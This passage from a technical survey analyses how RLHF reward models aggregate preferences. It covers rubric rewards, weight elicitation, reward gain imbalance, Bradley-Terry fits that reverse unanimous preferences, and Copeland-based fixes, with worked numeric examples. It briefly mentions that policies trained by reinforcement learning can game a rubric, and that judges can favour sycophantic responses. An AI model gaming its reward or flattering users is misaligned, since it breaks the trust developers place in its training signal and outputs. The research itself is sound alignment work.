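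A rubric can also keep out unwanted preferences by having no criterion that would reward them. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by demographic group, but none for which group benefits, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype. However, Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to imitate the best-scoring response from a fixed pool, which gives it much less opportunity to game the rubric than reinforcement learning does.

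### From objectives to a range of weights

Written principles rarely include weights, and a single fitted set can give a false impression of precision. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose keeping every set of weights consistent with the stated preferences. Their method, which they have not yet tested in experiments, has three steps.

The developer first lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve to save time, which the developer can measure as trip duration. Shi and Knox call such measurements outcome variables. The developer then removes redundant variables. A variable can be left out of the reward if each of its direct causes is either in the reward or can be left out by the same rule, and a standard algorithm finds the least burdensome sufficient set. A variable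 with no listed causes has to stay in if the developer wants it covered.

The third step finds the weights through comparisons. In the running example, the reward is w · safety + helpfulness, and a developer who prefers B to A and A to D has already narrowed w to between 2 and 5. The next question uses an invented pair, chosen to split that range: is a gain of 0.1 in safety worth a loss of 0.35 in helpfulness? A yes means w is above 3.5. Ten questions of this kind shrink the range from 3 to about 0.003. With more variables, the weights that fit the answers form a region in several dimensions, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

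Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other. Each question cuts through the middle of the region of possible weights, so some weights remain possible whichever answer is given. As a result, a mistaken answer goes unnoticed, and all later questions search the wrong half. A developer would benefit from repeating a few questions, even though the method is designed to avoid repetition.

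In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a language model could write a whole reward function from a description, without asking questions. They used simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often gave no better result than no description. They did better with a method close to Shi and Knox's, in which language models propose the features and the weights come from comparisons of imagined outcomes. This worked even when a language model made the comparisons from a written specification, without human labels, so language models, like people, seem better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it.

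### When equal weights are not equal

Suppose a developer gives safety and helpfulness equal weight. The judge always scores safe responses higher than unsafe ones, but the scores are close together, at 0.6 and 0.4. Its helpfulness scores are further apart, at 0.9 for helpful responses and 0.1 for unhelpful ones.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but unhelpful | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
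| Unsafe but helpful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The unsafe response scores much higher because meeting the helpfulness criterion adds 0.8 to a score and meeting the safety criterion adds only 0.2, so helpfulness counts four times as much. If the weight on safety is doubled, the safe response still loses, with a weighted total of 1.3 against 1.7. It scores higher only if the weight on safety is more than four times the weight on helpfulness.

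Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the gap between a criterion's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't its reward gain. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. For K equally weighted criteria, they split the difference between two responses' rewards exactly into three terms:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many criteria each response meets. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's deviations from its typical scores. In the example, both responses meet one criterion and the judge gives its typical scores, so B and E are zero and G accounts for the entire difference of 0.3.

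Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every gain equals 1, using the true labels to measure the gains, but this usually made the rankings worse. With raw scores from a small judge, Mistral-7B, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the safety score becomes 0.5 after division by 0.2, while the same error in the helpfulness score becomes only 0.125. A small gain may mean that the judge can't assess the criterion well, in which case it arguably should count for less, whatever the developer intended.

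Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores to a range estimated from the responses being compared, so that no single score can dominate. This raised ranking accuracy from 75.3% to 77.2%. Switching to a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, improved ranking more than clipping did, raising accuracy to 84.9% with unclipped scores. Clipping had a larger effect in policy training, where a model trained with clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained with raw scores. They concede that no formula that uses only the judge's scores can guarantee a correct ranking, because one can't tell from the scores which criteria a response truly meets.

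In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) drop the developer's weights. They treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty b and in discrimination a, which is how sharply they separate good responses from bad ones. The chance that a response of quality z meets a criterion is Φ(a · (z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. The reward is the z that best fits the response's full pattern of passes and failures, given a prior that favours average quality. Averaged over four datasets, policies trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than policies trained with a reward based on fixed points, though with only one training run for each method.

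Yazdani and colleagues also prove that meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts and the criteria's parameters stay fixed, so the method preserves feature monotonicity. But it assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, and safety and helpfulness often conflict. It also has no weight that a developer could raise to make safety count for more.

### Criteria that depend on each other

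Overlapping criteria can also distort their relative importance. If a rubric has one criterion for helpfulness and two that measure nearly the same aspect of safety, all with equal weights and gains, safety counts double. Removing redundant variables, as Shi and Knox do, helps with this overlap, but not with cases where one criterion should count only if another is met. For example, a plain sum gives a medical answer credit for citing plenty of evidence even if it gets the facts wrong.

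Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model map such dependencies in advance, and then discount a criterion when its prerequisite fails. With scores between 0 and 1 and a single prerequisite, the rule is

adjusted score = score · (p + (1 − p) · λ)

where p is the prerequisite's adjusted score and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails completely. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain situations. Suppose an answer scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for evidence. A plain average gives it 0.5. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the evidence score drops to 0.9 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2), or about 0.25, and the average falls to 0.18.

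This raised a trained Qwen model's average score on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law from 66.4 to 72.6. Removing all credit whenever a prerequisite failed lowered the average to 64.0, probably because judges make mistakes and a hard cut-off turns each one into a large error. Even the softer rule removes much of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met. It kept only 27% of that credit in an automated test and 65% in cases that people had labelled. Human checkers found 91.7% of a sample of the mapped dependencies valid, but Lv and colleagues did not measure how many the map had missed.

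The rule can also conflict with feature monotonicity. If all weights are positive, raising a score never lowers the reward. But suppose a response earns 1 point for giving clinical advice and loses 2 points if it gives that advice without the necessary caveats. For a response without caveats, a higher score for clinical advice then lowers the reward. A developer may well want this, but then can't also require the reward to rise with that score.

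### What the principles guarantee

When principles are used only to generate comparisons, the guarantee is no stronger than with a penalty, and the model can still violate the principles on other pairs. In Rosset and colleagues' tests on new questions, the small model trained on all five axioms preferred merged answers to the best human answer 97% of the time, as the thoroughness axiom requires. But it preferred answers written with search results to answers written without them only 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the model trained on upvotes alone. Training on some axioms had apparently weakened another, whose basic pair had failed the human check. A version with 7 billion parameters reached 74%, so the small model's size was probably part of the problem.

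A rubric with fixed signs guarantees the direction in which each score moves the reward, but the scores themselves still depend on the judge. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even a heavy penalty on sycophancy can favour the more sycophantic of two responses if the judge gives that response the lower sycophancy score. The rubric also does not constrain behaviour it omits.

Defenders of written principles can reply that these methods cover requirements no formula captures, such as truthfulness, and that human labels are an unreliable substitute. When Rosset and colleagues asked people to choose between a ChatGPT answer backed by search results and an answer with falsified facts, they chose the false one about a quarter of the time. Labels would have recorded those choices as correct, whereas the recipe marks the false answer as worse because it was deliberately falsified. Stricter methods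 also need judgment, since their safety score usually comes from a model applying a written description of what safe means.

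## How ordinary preference training breaks unanimity and monotonicity

Developers usually turn comparisons, whether from annotators or written principles, into a reward by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting reward satisfies unanimity when each response has its own score, but it may not when a model computes all scores from the same weights, as a reward model must to score responses that nobody has compared.

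### A separate score for each response

Suppose that many voters rank the same set of responses to one prompt, and that the data contain every pair equally often. Write P(y, z) for the share of voters who prefer y to z, and let training choose each score r(y) freely. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) leaves the total loss unchanged. The pair y and z contributes σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z) to the slope of the loss, which is the predicted share minus the true one. These differences must cancel out over all z, so

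average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed ranking candidates this way in the eighteenth century. If each response counts as tied with itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

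The Borda count satisfies unanimity. A voter who prefers a to b also prefers a to everything they rank below b. So if all voters prefer a to b, a does at least as well as b against every other response and also beats b, which gives a the higher Borda score.

Even with free scores, a Bradley-Terry fit can fail pairwise majority consistency. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Over all pairwise contests, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the fit puts red first, although a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. The fit still respects unanimity in this example, since all five people prefer red to green and red gets the higher score.

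### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Ge and colleagues studied reward models with a linear scoring layer on a frozen embedding, and showed that unanimity can also fail when the scores share weights. For example, a two-number embedding might place three responses at K = (2, 1), L = (1, 1) and M = (0, 0). Two-thirds of voters rank them K, L, M, and one-third rank them M, L, K.

Each pair splits two to one, which a reward gap of log 2 (about 0.69) would match exactly. But gaps of 0.69 between K and L and between L and M add up to 1.39 between K and M, which predicts a split of 80 to 20. The best compromise has gaps of 0.468 between neighbours and 0.936 between K and M. The only weights that produce it are (0.468, 0).

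We now add a near-copy of each response: K′ at (2 − e, 1), L′ at (1 − e, 1) and M′ at (−e, e/2), where e is a small positive number. The larger group ranks the six responses K, K′, L, L′, M′, M. The smaller group ranks them M′, M, L′, L, K′, K. The groups disagree about every pair except M and M′, where everyone prefers M′. Yet the weights (0.468, 0) give M a reward of 0 and M′ a reward of −0.468 · e.

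Training on all six responses barely changes those weights. If e were zero, each copy would sit exactly on its original. Every comparison among K, L and M would then appear four times, and the three comparisons between a response and its own copy would each cost log 2 whatever the weights. The total loss would be four times the old loss plus a constant, so the best weights would be the same as before. A small e changes the loss only slightly, and the best weights move only slightly too. With e = 0.1 they come to about (0.42, 0.09):

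| Response | Position | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| K′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| L | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| L′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| M | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The embedding is not to blame. The larger group's scores in the table come from the weights (1, 3), so a linear reward with those weights would have ranked M′ above M. It would also have met pairwise majority consistency, because two-thirds of voters hold exactly that ranking. The fitted reward therefore violates both axioms at once. (Ge and colleagues' own proof gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), but these put M above M′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note an incorrect vector in the proof and say that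 correcting it establishes the theorem.)

Training leaves the reversal in place because correcting it would raise the loss overall. For M′ to score above M, the second weight has to be more than twice the first. The best weights at that boundary are about (0.22, 0.43), and they add roughly 0.05 per voter to the loss on the twelve comparisons between different groups of copies. Bringing M′ level with M offsets only about 0.23 · e of this increase, which is 0.002 when e is 0.01.

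Ge and colleagues proved the result for any convex loss that never falls as the wrong response scores further above the right one and that can drop below its value at a tie. This includes the Bradley-Terry loss and margin losses with a constant margin, like the one Rosset and colleagues used for their generated pairs. For every such loss, there are responses and voters for which the best linear reward violates both axioms. More data would not help, since the theorem already assumes that every voter has ranked every response.

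### A limited budget

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the reversal with a one-voter example. The voter scores responses with the weights (0.2, 1). The responses sit at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so they score 0.2, 0 and 0.008, and the voter ranks the third above the second. The fitted weight vector may have length at most 1. The first response is far from the other two, and almost all of the difference is in the first coordinate. The second and third are so close together that comparing them adds about log 2 to the loss whatever the weights are. Training therefore puts nearly all the available length into the first weight, and the third response, whose first coordinate is negative, ends up below the second.

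Without the limit, training could keep lengthening the weights in the voter's direction until it had ranked all three pairs correctly and driven the loss close to zero. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a finite budget. Comparisons that are long or point in a common direction most influence how training uses that budget.

The example with K, L and M has no explicit limit on the size of the weights, but disagreement has the same effect. When two groups disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction raises the training loss because it strongly contradicts one of the groups. The disputed pairs therefore keep the weights small, and the difference between the options in the one undisputed pair is too small to have much influence. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would presumably limit them further.

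Preference data are full of near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers usually sample the responses from a language model, which tends to give the same few answers in many wordings. Reversing the order of two nearly identical responses can do real harm, even though the gap in the table is only 0.04, because responses with similar embeddings can still differ in one dangerous detail. Policy training also magnifies small gaps. If M and M′ start out equally likely and β is 50, the policy formula makes M almost seven times as likely as M′.

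### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that failures of unanimity matter more for methods such as Constitutional AI, where the voters are a few written principles, than for methods with many annotators, who rarely all agree. By the formula given earlier for independent scores, three principles would agree on a quarter of all pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each principle corresponds to a direction in the embedding. Interpretability research supports this assumption for some concepts, but it is a simplification.

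The table then shows scores on two principles. The larger group's score becomes helpfulness, with two-thirds of the weight, and the smaller group's becomes harmlessness, with one-third. M′ is both more helpful and more harmless than M, but it gets a lower reward. C and D in the running example are related in the same way. Here unanimity among the principles is equivalent to feature monotonicity in their scores, and ordinary training can violate both.

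One can even see how. The fitted reward in the table equals

0.03 · helpfulness − 0.39 · harmlessness

so harmlessness has a negative weight, although a third of the votes went to the more harmless response every time. The two scores almost always point in opposite directions in these data, and helpfulness wins two votes out of three. A low harmlessness score is therefore a good predictor of winning, and the Bradley-Terry loss rewards good prediction. Forbidding negative weights, as in Gaebler and colleagues' constrained rubric, would rule out the reversal.

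### Larger reward models

Most reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of two numbers, which helps. Nasipuri and colleagues note that when the embedding has d numbers, a linear reward can rank any d + 1 responses in any order, unless their embeddings all lie on a single hyperplane. The small reward model described at the start has an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so the limit is 2,049 responses, and preference datasets usually contain far more.

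Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a richer formula does not solve the problem for two families of model, whatever fixed limit is set on the formula's complexity. One family is polynomials, which can include squares and products of the embedding's numbers up to some maximum degree. They place two responses at the same point and position the others so that a simple linear formula gives every response its ideal score. They use enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree can do the same. They then move one of the first two slightly, in a direction that every voter likes but in which the linear formula's score falls. The best polynomial hardly changes, so it ranks that pair the wrong way round. The construction needs only two dimensions and three voters, with 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It also violates pairwise majority consistency.

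The other family is neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any number of hidden units from two upwards, Hollender and Kraiczy found a finite bound on the weights for which unanimity can still fail. This proof uses many more responses, and the number grows with the cube of the number of units. It uses 27 responses for two units and about 200 million for 512, the size of the scoring head in the small reward model. Smaller examples may well exist.

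Both theorems start with a fixed model and show that some dataset makes it fail. A developer instead starts with a fixed dataset and can enlarge the model somewhat. If the model is large enough to give each response in the data any score, it behaves as in the unrestricted case and satisfies unanimity for those responses, but not necessarily for new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to networks of any fixed depth and to transformers, the architecture behind language models, but nobody has proved this.

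### When a new comparison lowers the preferred response

Training monotonicity requires less than unanimity, since a may gain on b and still end up below it. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. At each step they measured how the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, although one would expect the chosen response's to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions behaved somewhat better, but not reliably.

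The experiment shows that the individual version of the axiom fails. The pairwise version, which concerns only the gap between the two scores, is much safer. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Add a comparison favouring a over b with a tiny weight ε, and retrain. Bareilles and colleagues showed that, for the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap r(a) − r(b) changes by approximately

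ε · σ(r(b) − r(a)) · vᵀH⁻¹v

Here v lists how fast the gap grows as each of the model's weights increases, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The new comparison pushes the weights in the direction v, H⁻¹ converts that push into a shift of the loss's minimum, and multiplying by vᵀ gives the effect on the gap. Because the loss curves upwards everywhere, vᵀH⁻¹v is positive unless v is zero, so the gap widens. Bareilles and colleagues call this local pairwise monotonicity, and it holds for direct preference optimisation as well as for reward models.

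For a's own score, the formula has uᵀH⁻¹v in place of vᵀH⁻¹v, where u lists how fast a's score grows with each weight. That product can be negative. Suppose the reward is w times the number of technical terms in a response, and w starts at zero. Response a has one such term, b has two and c has none. A new comparison favours a over b, so training lowers w, say to −0.1. The reward of a falls to −0.1 and that of b to −0.2. The gap between a and b widens as expected, but a now scores below c, which nobody compared with anything. If all three responses started at 33% and β is 5, the vote for a lowers its probability to 31%, while b falls to 19% and c rises to 51%.

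To rule this out, a's lead over every other response would have to grow, not only its lead over b. Bareilles and colleagues prove that it does when each response has its own free score, a case in which unanimity also holds. For models with shared weights, they give a sufficient condition for a's own score to rise, but it involves a matrix with a row for every possible response. They think a language model is very unlikely to satisfy this condition.

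The local guarantee applies only to a tiny change at an exact minimum, and developers normally stop training a large network before it reaches one. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the weights can move without affecting the loss, a case the theorem excludes. Bareilles and colleagues reply that a single comparison does have a tiny weight in a dataset of normal size. They also proved that one small training step on a single comparison widens the gap even away from a minimum, provided v isn't zero.

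For a linear reward on a frozen embedding, with a suitable penalty on large coefficients, the guarantee is stronger and covers any number of added comparisons of any weight. So the model in the table satisfies training monotonicity even though it violates unanimity. Each extra copy of the comparison between M′ and M raises M′ relative to M, but one copy isn't enough to put M′ ahead. With e = 0.1, M′ overtakes M once that comparison counts about four and a half times as much as the others, and with e = 0.01, about forty times as much. A developer who knew which pairs were unanimous could give them that extra weight. More systematic repairs change the choice of data or the rule for combining votes.

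### How much this matters in practice

RLHF has produced many useful systems, which seems inconsistent with the idea that it fails the most basic tests of a voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. The theorems about majorities assume that many people vote on each pair of responses, but in practice usually only one person does, so the recorded share for each pair is 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues proved that under this condition Bradley-Terry training satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It is also Condorcet consistent, meaning that a response that beats every other one in pairwise votes gets the highest reward.

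Where several people label a pair, Halpern and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. With such labels, a response's Borda score depends only on how many contests it wins, which is the basis of the Copeland rule from voting theory. In the colours example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so training on majority labels ranks them blue, red, green, as the majority does. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already process their labels this way.

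The reply is weaker than it looks because the guarantee applies to the recorded labels and implies little about the people whose views they sample. When only one person labels each pair, that person counts as the majority. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b, a randomly chosen annotator picks b 40% of the time, and the guarantee then favors b.

Nasipuri and colleagues point out that Xiao and colleagues' proof places no restriction on the reward function, so it does not cover the shared weights that cause unanimity to fail. Ge and colleagues examined majority labels for linear rewards and found that the labels still restore pairwise majority consistency whenever some choice of weights can produce the majority's ranking, but do not restore unanimity.

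Defenders of current practice can also say that all these failures are worst cases. Ge and colleagues describe their own results as theoretical, and proving that some dataset causes a reversal doesn't show how often real datasets do. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers train the embedding together with the scoring layer, so a linear reward on a frozen embedding is a convenient special case.

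Nasipuri and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of how often this happens. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people debating a question. In each of 2,710 groups, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 groups, represented each statement as a 768-number embedding from a small frozen language model, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7% of those on which only a majority did. A fitting method designed around the axioms reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same embedding. Most of the reversals therefore came from the original fitting method, since a linear reward on the same embedding could avoid them.

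Some of the "unanimous" pairs behind these figures were probably contested, because five people drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree one time in sixteen. Both methods were scored on the comparisons they had been fitted to, so the figures show what a linear reward can express but not how well it generalises. A linear layer on a small frozen model is also very different from the reward models in commercial use, for which comparable figures do not seem to have been published. A developer with several labels for each pair could easily produce them by counting how many unanimous pairs the finished model reverses.

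## Aggregation rules that enforce unanimity and majority preference

If a reward model reverses unanimous preferences, its developer can change how votes become a reward or which comparisons the model learns from. These fixes differ in their assumptions about voters and in whether their guarantees cover responses nobody has compared.

### Majority labels

The simplest fix is to give each pair a single label for the majority's choice, which restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove the majority result as follows. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, they get every label right, so scaling them up brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds at least log 2 to the loss.

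In the example with K, L and M, majority labels put M′ back above M, because the larger group's ranking is also the majority's. But in the proof, the weights can grow without limit. Consistent majority labels look like one person's votes, and Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example shows that training can still reverse a pair if the weights are limited. Weight decay or early stopping may therefore undo the guarantee.

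Unanimity can fail even without such limits. Ge and colleagues give an example in which each response is represented by four numbers. Two responses lie on each axis, at 1 and −1, and a ninth response, Z, lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A majority prefers Z to each of the others, but no linear reward can put Z first. Z's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the two responses on that weight's axis earns the full amount. Some response Q must therefore outrank Z. For every possible Q, there is a group of five voters who produce these majorities and all prefer Z to Q. A linear rule that uses only majority labels can't distinguish these groups, because the labels don't record whether a vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Whichever Q the rule ranks above Z, it violates unanimity for one of the groups.

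### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues' own rule therefore takes the unanimous pairs as a separate input. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats by majority.
2. For every pair in which all voters prefer a to b, require r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1.
3. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and test whether it can come first, by adding the requirement that it outscore every other response by at least 1. If no weights satisfy all the requirements, try the response with the next highest score.
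4. Keep the winner in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue until every response has a place.

Each test is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The required gap of 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies every gap by the same constant.

In the six-response example with e = 0.1, the Copeland scores run from 5 for K down to 0 for M, and every response passes its test at the first attempt. The smallest weights that meet the requirements are (10, 40):

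| Response | K | K′ | L | L′ | M′ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 60 | 59 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0 |

M′ now beats M, as everyone wanted. But K leads K′ by 1 and L′ leads M′ by 48, although the same two-to-one majority supports both preferences. The rule determines only the order, and the gaps depend on where the responses lie in the embedding. Before training a policy, a developer would have to set the gaps some other way, for example by choosing the weights with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss among those that keep the order and a minimum gap.

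Ge and colleagues proved that the rule satisfies four axioms. Unanimity holds because step 2 imposes it. Pairwise majority consistency holds because, if a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, the Copeland scores follow that ranking and every test succeeds. The third axiom, majority consistency, means that if most voters rank a response first, the rule does too. The fourth, winner monotonicity, means that the top response stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. Winner monotonicity is narrower than training monotonicity, which also applies to lower-ranked responses.

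The rule fails another axiom, separability. It can give the same ranking for two groups of voters separately, but pooling their votes can give a different one. Ge and colleagues give an example in which response a comes first in both groups and b comes first in the combined vote. A developer who collects annotations in batches could run into this.

With 1,000 responses, the rule may need about half a million linear programs. Instead of everyone's complete ranking, it needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from a sample. However, a small sample can make a contested pair look unanimous, and the rule then enforces that preference as strictly as a truly unanimous one.

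The rule also assumes that every voter's ranking comes from some linear reward. This guarantees that the unanimity requirements are compatible, since any one voter's weights satisfy them all. Real voters' rankings may not fit this assumption. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example in which each response is embedded as one number, with a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. A positive weight ranks them c, b, a and a negative weight ranks them a, b, c, so a linear reward can't produce the other four rankings. If the number is length, no linear reward fits a voter who likes medium-length answers best. If all voters rank b first, no response passes the test for first place and the rule returns nothing.

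### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters by giving each response y its own correction ε:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + ε(y)

Here x(y) is the embedding and θ the list of weights. For the three responses on a line, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for b give b a reward of 2.001, c a reward of 2 and a a reward of 0. Since large enough corrections could produce any ranking, the method keeps them as small as possible:

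1. Record the majority's choice on each pair.
2. If these choices contain a cycle, order the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop every choice that contradicts this order.
3. Find weights between −1 and 1, and corrections with the smallest total size, such that the winner of every remaining pair outscores the loser by at least a small margin η.

Step 2 never drops a unanimous pair. If everyone prefers a to b, any response that beats a also beats b. Since b also loses to a, it has more losses than a and comes later. The three annotators' preferences form a Condorcet cycle over A, B and D in which each response loses once, so their order is arbitrary. Ordering them A, B, D drops the majority's preference for D over A and keeps its preferences for A over B and B over D.

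Step 3 is a single linear program that always has a solution. For any set of voters, the resulting reward satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and it gives the highest rank to any response that beats all others.

Nasipuri and colleagues use the total size of the corrections to measure how far the votes are from anything a linear reward could express. Interpreting that total requires a baseline, such as the total needed when the weight is zero. In the three-response example with the ranking b, c, a, the smallest total is 1.5η, all of it applied to b, with a weight of η/2. With a weight of zero, corrections alone could produce the ranking with a total of 2η, so the embedding contributes little there.

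### Testing whether a linear reward is enough

If all the corrections are zero, a linear reward meets every requirement by itself. But the program may add corrections even when a linear reward produces the right order, because the weights are limited and the gaps may be smaller than η. A smaller η would have made those corrections unnecessary. Ge and colleagues' linear program avoids this problem because it does not limit the weights. It tests only whether some weights give every required pair a gap of at least 1, which completes the consistency check described earlier for lists of requirements.

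Nasipuri and colleagues show that when no linear reward can satisfy all the requirements, there is always a specific contradiction among them. Each required pair has a difference, which is the winner's embedding minus the loser's. A linear reward can satisfy all the requirements if and only if no combination of these differences, with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the three-response example, the difference is −1 for b over c and 1 for b over a. These add up to zero, so any weight that makes one reward gap positive makes the other negative. A developer can use such a combination to find the clashing requirements, then drop one or add a feature to the embedding that separates the responses.

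### What happens without the corrections

The corrections apply only to responses in the data. A policy in training keeps generating new responses, which have no corrections, so in practice a developer can use only the weights and loses the guarantee.

The weights may be a poor choice by themselves. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four responses and one voter, in which minimizing the corrections gives a negative weight that ranks four of the six pairs wrongly, while a positive weight would rank only two wrongly. They therefore add a penalty, multiplied by a parameter λ, for each pair whose gap falls below η without the corrections. Setting λ = 30 gives the positive weight and raises the total size of the corrections from 3.0 to 4.95.

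The low reversal rates on the Habermas Machine data in the previous section came from this version. Over all required pairs, its weights reversed 1.39%, against 17.51% for the linear Bradley-Terry fit, again on the pairs used for fitting. Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on held-out groups. The method had 768 weights to fit 500 short rankings, which leaves a lot of room for memorising them. They also repeated the experiment after compressing the embedding to fewer numbers:

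| Numbers in embedding | All pairs, Bradley-Terry | All pairs, new method | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The new method's large advantage appears only with the full embedding. The additional numbers may carry information that voters care about, or there may be enough weights to fit almost any set of rankings. Telling these explanations apart would require held-out data. The Bradley-Terry fit may also have been at a disadvantage, because its optimiser stopped after at most 100 iterations and was limited to weights between −1 and 1.

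With 500 numbers or fewer, the new method reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley-Terry did, probably because it penalizes reversing a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote equally, while the Bradley-Terry loss counts every vote. Without the corrections, the method is a linear rule that uses only majorities, so by Ge and colleagues' theorem it can't guarantee unanimity.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. With linear rewards and linear voters, a comparison between two responses depends only on the difference between their embeddings. The direction of that difference determines which voters prefer the change, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in training. Unanimity can then be defined over the whole embedding space, including responses that nobody has seen. If every voter prefers a move in some direction, the reward must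 rise in that direction.

They proved that training on comparisons satisfies it under these assumptions:

- Every voter is linear, and at least two of them have different directions.
- The comparisons cover all directions uniformly, and every voter judges all of them.
- All the differences have the same length, or their lengths vary in a way that depends on neither the direction nor the voter.

The Bradley-Terry loss qualifies, as do many other convex losses. The proof uses the symmetry of uniform data, which are distributed the same way in every direction. For weights of a given length, a voter's loss therefore depends only on the angle between the weights and that voter's direction, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If the reward fell in a direction that every voter likes, rotating the weights towards that direction could reduce their angle to every voter's direction. This would lower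 every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best.

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the same symmetry implies that the best weights point along the average of the voters' directions, after each is scaled to length 1. In the six-response example, the larger group's weights are (1, 3) and the smaller group's are (−1, 0). The average of the scaled weights, with the larger group counted twice, is about (−0.12, 0.63). This gives M′ a reward of 0.04 and M a reward of 0, so M′ still ranks above M, as every voter prefers. But L gets 0.51 and K only 0.39, although two-thirds of voters prefer K.

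Hollender and Kraiczy proved that pairwise majority consistency can fail in this way even with perfectly uniform data. They also question whether the axiom is desirable here. With two groups, it makes the reward follow the larger group completely and switch to the other as soon as the first group's share falls below half, whereas an average changes gradually.

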